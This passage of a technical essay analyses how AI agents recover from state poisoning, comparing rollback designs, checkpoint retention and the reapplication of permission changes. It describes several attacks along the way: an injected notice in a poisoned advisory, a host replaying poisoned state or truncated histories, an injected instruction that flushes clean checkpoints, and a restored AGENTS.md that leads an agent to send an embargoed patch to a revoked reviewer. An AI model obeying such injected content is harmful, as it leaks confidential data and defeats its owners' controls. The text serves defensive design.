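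Rebound enforces rules about who may roll back to what, but the owner has to write them, which was the conference reviewers' one noteworthy concern about the paper. A poor rule could let an employee rewind an agent through the monitor to reuse an approval, with a valid log entry each time. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two of three administrators to approve a tombstone, or limiting how many tombstones anyone can issue in a given time, but built neither. For agents, an approval rule for rollbacks would be at least as useful as one for tombstones.

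### What the history costs

Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on software deployment, not agents. They added it to GitLab CI, a service that automatically builds, tests and releases software, and measured three projects with 5 to 25 protected objects per release. Rebound added less than a second to building and deploying a ten-line program and a small AI inference engine. For the database SQLite, it increased the time from 220 to about 230 seconds, or by under 5%. A rollback took about 20 seconds in all three projects, and Rebound accounted for less than a second of that.

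After 100 releases of 25 objects each, looking up an entry and its proof took less than 13 milliseconds. Reconstructing the full history of one object took about 600 milliseconds, because the auditor's software has to go through the entire log.

An agent would commit much more often than a team releases software. Each update took about 0.4 seconds per object with an empty history and up to a second after 100 releases, compared with 30 to 40 milliseconds for Nimble. Burke and colleagues attribute much of this delay to the software library they used for the trees, which limits how often a root can be sealed. An agent that waits several seconds for each model reply can tolerate an extra second per query, provided it treats its whole state as one object. With 25 separate files, the delay could reach 25 seconds.

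The history would also grow faster. The 100 releases produced about 2,700 tree entries, and an update to a single object adds three. An agent that updates its state every 20 seconds would reach 2,700 entries in five hours, and the published measurements don't cover histories longer than that.

### How ElephantAgent recovers

ElephantAgent uses a ledger of digests, so its recovery procedure differs from Rebound's. An auditor first names the earliest step at which unwanted content entered the agent's state. The guard then

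1. picks the latest snapshot from before that step,
2. verifies the ledger's receipt for the snapshot and compares the snapshot's digest with the one in the receipt,
3. ends the old ledger with a terminal entry,
4. opens a new ledger, with the digest of the restored state as entry 0.

The terminal entry is necessary because the host may have kept a copy of the poisoned state. Suppose the old ledger ended at entry 90 and the guard just opened a new one. The host could put back the poisoned files and the sealed record that points to the old ledger. The guard would query that ledger, find that entry 90 matches, and continue from the poisoned state. To prevent this, the guard adds entry 91, which contains the hash of a special marker. The marker's encoding differs from that of any possible agent state, so no state can match the old ledger again.

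Jin and colleagues tested this on the ten sessions in which their auditor had found the injected notice. All ten recoveries restored step 2, the last step before the notice, in a median of 1.80 seconds. Attesting the ledger service took 1.61 seconds of this, and verifying and maintaining the state took 40 milliseconds. The procedure is fast once somebody knows which step was bad. But each recovery discarded only three steps, so the tests don't show how well an owner copes with losing a month of work.

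Recovery verifies that the chosen state is genuine, but not that it is the latest clean state. The host can replace the sealed history and snapshots with older copies whose records all have valid receipts. Jin and colleagues note that this limits recovery to earlier versions. For the owner, this resembles a second-order rollback, because the shortened history leads them to restore an older state than necessary. Comparing the last exported record with the last entry in the remote ledger would reveal the missing records.

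In ElephantAgent's published design, the new ledger doesn't refer to the old one. Entry 0 contains only the digest of the restored state, and the terminal entry only the marker. An auditor with only the two remote ledgers can't tell that one continues the other, whereas Rebound's origin pointer makes that link explicit. ElephantAgent's owner should therefore keep a separate record of each recovery.

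### Keeping a clean state long enough

Recovery needs a snapshot from before the compromise, so the system has to keep snapshots for longer than a compromise can go unnoticed. Suppose it keeps the K newest checkpoints and makes one every I hours. The oldest is then at least (K − 1)I hours old. If the compromise began D hours ago, a clean checkpoint is certain to remain only if

(K − 1)I > D.

Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, keeps 20 checkpoints per project by default once a user turns checkpoints on. If a session adds one every three minutes, the 20 checkpoints cover only 57 minutes.

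For the auditor with an 80% chance per daily audit, the delay stays within 74 hours in 99% of cases. At one checkpoint every three minutes around the clock, covering that period requires storing about 1,480 checkpoints. If the same auditor works every six hours, the 99% limit falls to 20 hours and the number of stored checkpoints to about 400.

An attacker can also deliberately push out all the clean checkpoints by injecting an instruction to add a line to some file every turn. This would take about twenty turns.

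Hermes has two more limits that can cause it to delete a clean checkpoint. All projects share a 500-megabyte store, and when it is full, Hermes deletes the oldest checkpoint from each project in turn, keeping at least one per project. It also deletes the checkpoints of projects untouched for seven days. Users can change all these settings. The defaults suit the feature's purpose, which is to help a user who notices a bad edit within minutes.

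According to Wu and colleagues, LangGraph, Cline and E2B have no default retention limit, and CrewAI has one only if the developer sets it. Unlimited retention solves the problem until storage runs out. Thinning out older snapshots, as many backup systems do, uses less storage. Keeping 24 hourly, 30 daily and 12 monthly snapshots takes 66 copies and reaches back a year. However, because the older snapshots are further apart, the owner loses more legitimate work in a recovery. If the compromise began ten days ago, the nearest clean snapshot may be a day older than the first bad step. The system should also keep each snapshot until somebody has audited it.

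Even if a checkpoint still exists, restoring it may not remove the whole compromise. When a user restores files in Hermes, it undoes only the last turn of the conversation. If the files come from ten turns back, an injected instruction from five turns ago stays in the agent's context. The user can remove the turns since the checkpoint with a separate command, `/undo`, which rewinds the conversation but not the files.

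A rollback may also leave a malicious change made through a shell command in place, because Hermes skips the user's own edits by default and would presumably treat the change as one. Hermes lists the skipped files, and the user can compare versions with `/rollback diff` before forcing a full restore.

### Reapplying what the owner had withdrawn

Returning to an earlier state also discards every legitimate change made since the chosen snapshot. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the user can reapply such changes after the recovery. For security changes, it matters when the user does so. The example below uses the organisation from the AGENTS.md attack, in which an attacker restored an outdated list of approved reviewers, but this time nobody tampers with the files.

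| Ledger entry | Event |
|---|---|
| 102 | Last clean state. Version 1 of AGENTS.md approves the outside vendor's Reviewer-A. |
| 103 | The agent reads a poisoned advisory, and an injected notice enters its transcript. |
| 110 | The organisation commits version 2, which withdraws Reviewer-A's approval for confidential data. |
| 130 | An audit finds the notice and traces it to entry 103. |

The guard restores the state from entry 102 and opens a new ledger. This removes the notice but also brings back version 1 of AGENTS.md. If a user now asks the agent to submit an embargoed patch, the agent may send it to Reviewer-A, as in the attack. The freshness check succeeds because the restored state is the latest entry in the new ledger.

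Recoveries will regularly discard permission changes if permissions change often. If an organisation makes three permission changes a week, at random times, a recovery that goes back 20 hours has a 30% chance of discarding at least one of them, since 1 − e^(−3 × 20/168) ≈ 0.30. For a recovery that goes back 74 hours, the chance is 73%. An attacker who wants an old permission back could poison the agent in an obvious way and wait for the owner to restore the agent to an earlier state.

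The remedy is to reapply security changes before the agent resumes work:

1. Keep the agent disconnected from its tools after the restore.
2. Compare the permissions and instructions in entry 102 with those in entry 130, and list the differences.
3. Put the withdrawals and security fixes back in place.
4. Commit the corrected state, and only then reconnect the tools.

In ElephantAgent, the owner would restore version 2 of AGENTS.md, approve the change and, as with any approved edit, send a harmless query to commit it. Until that query finishes, the host can still bring back version 1. Committing version 2 as part of entry 0 would prevent this, but the recovery procedure accepts only a state that exactly matches a recorded digest, and the old transcript and new AGENTS.md never existed together. The owner would have to approve the combination by hand as the initial state of a new session.

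The list of differences comes from the same history that the host can delete. An organisation should therefore keep a second record of its permission changes somewhere the agent can't write to, such as a separate version-control server.

Not every change should be reapplied, because the agent may have persuaded someone to approve a new supplier or relax a limit while it was poisoned. Changes that remove permissions are fairly safe to reapply at once, since the worst they usually do is block legitimate work, but those that grant permissions should wait until somebody has reviewed them again.

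Rebound can roll back selected objects, so the owner could instead return the agent's notes and transcript to entry 102 and leave AGENTS.md at version 2. This works only for objects that don't depend on each other. Burke and colleagues warn that rolling a program back without its matching configuration can break a release. A permission list is a good candidate for separate treatment because it seldom depends on what the agent has written.

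Even then, the restored transcript may contain an earlier remark that Reviewer-A is approved. In Nakayashiki's experiments, models often followed an outdated memory without looking up its source, so the owner should also tell the agent that the approval has ended. Neither method reverses what the agent did between entries 103 and 130, so if it sent a patch to the wrong reviewer in that time, the reviewer still has it.
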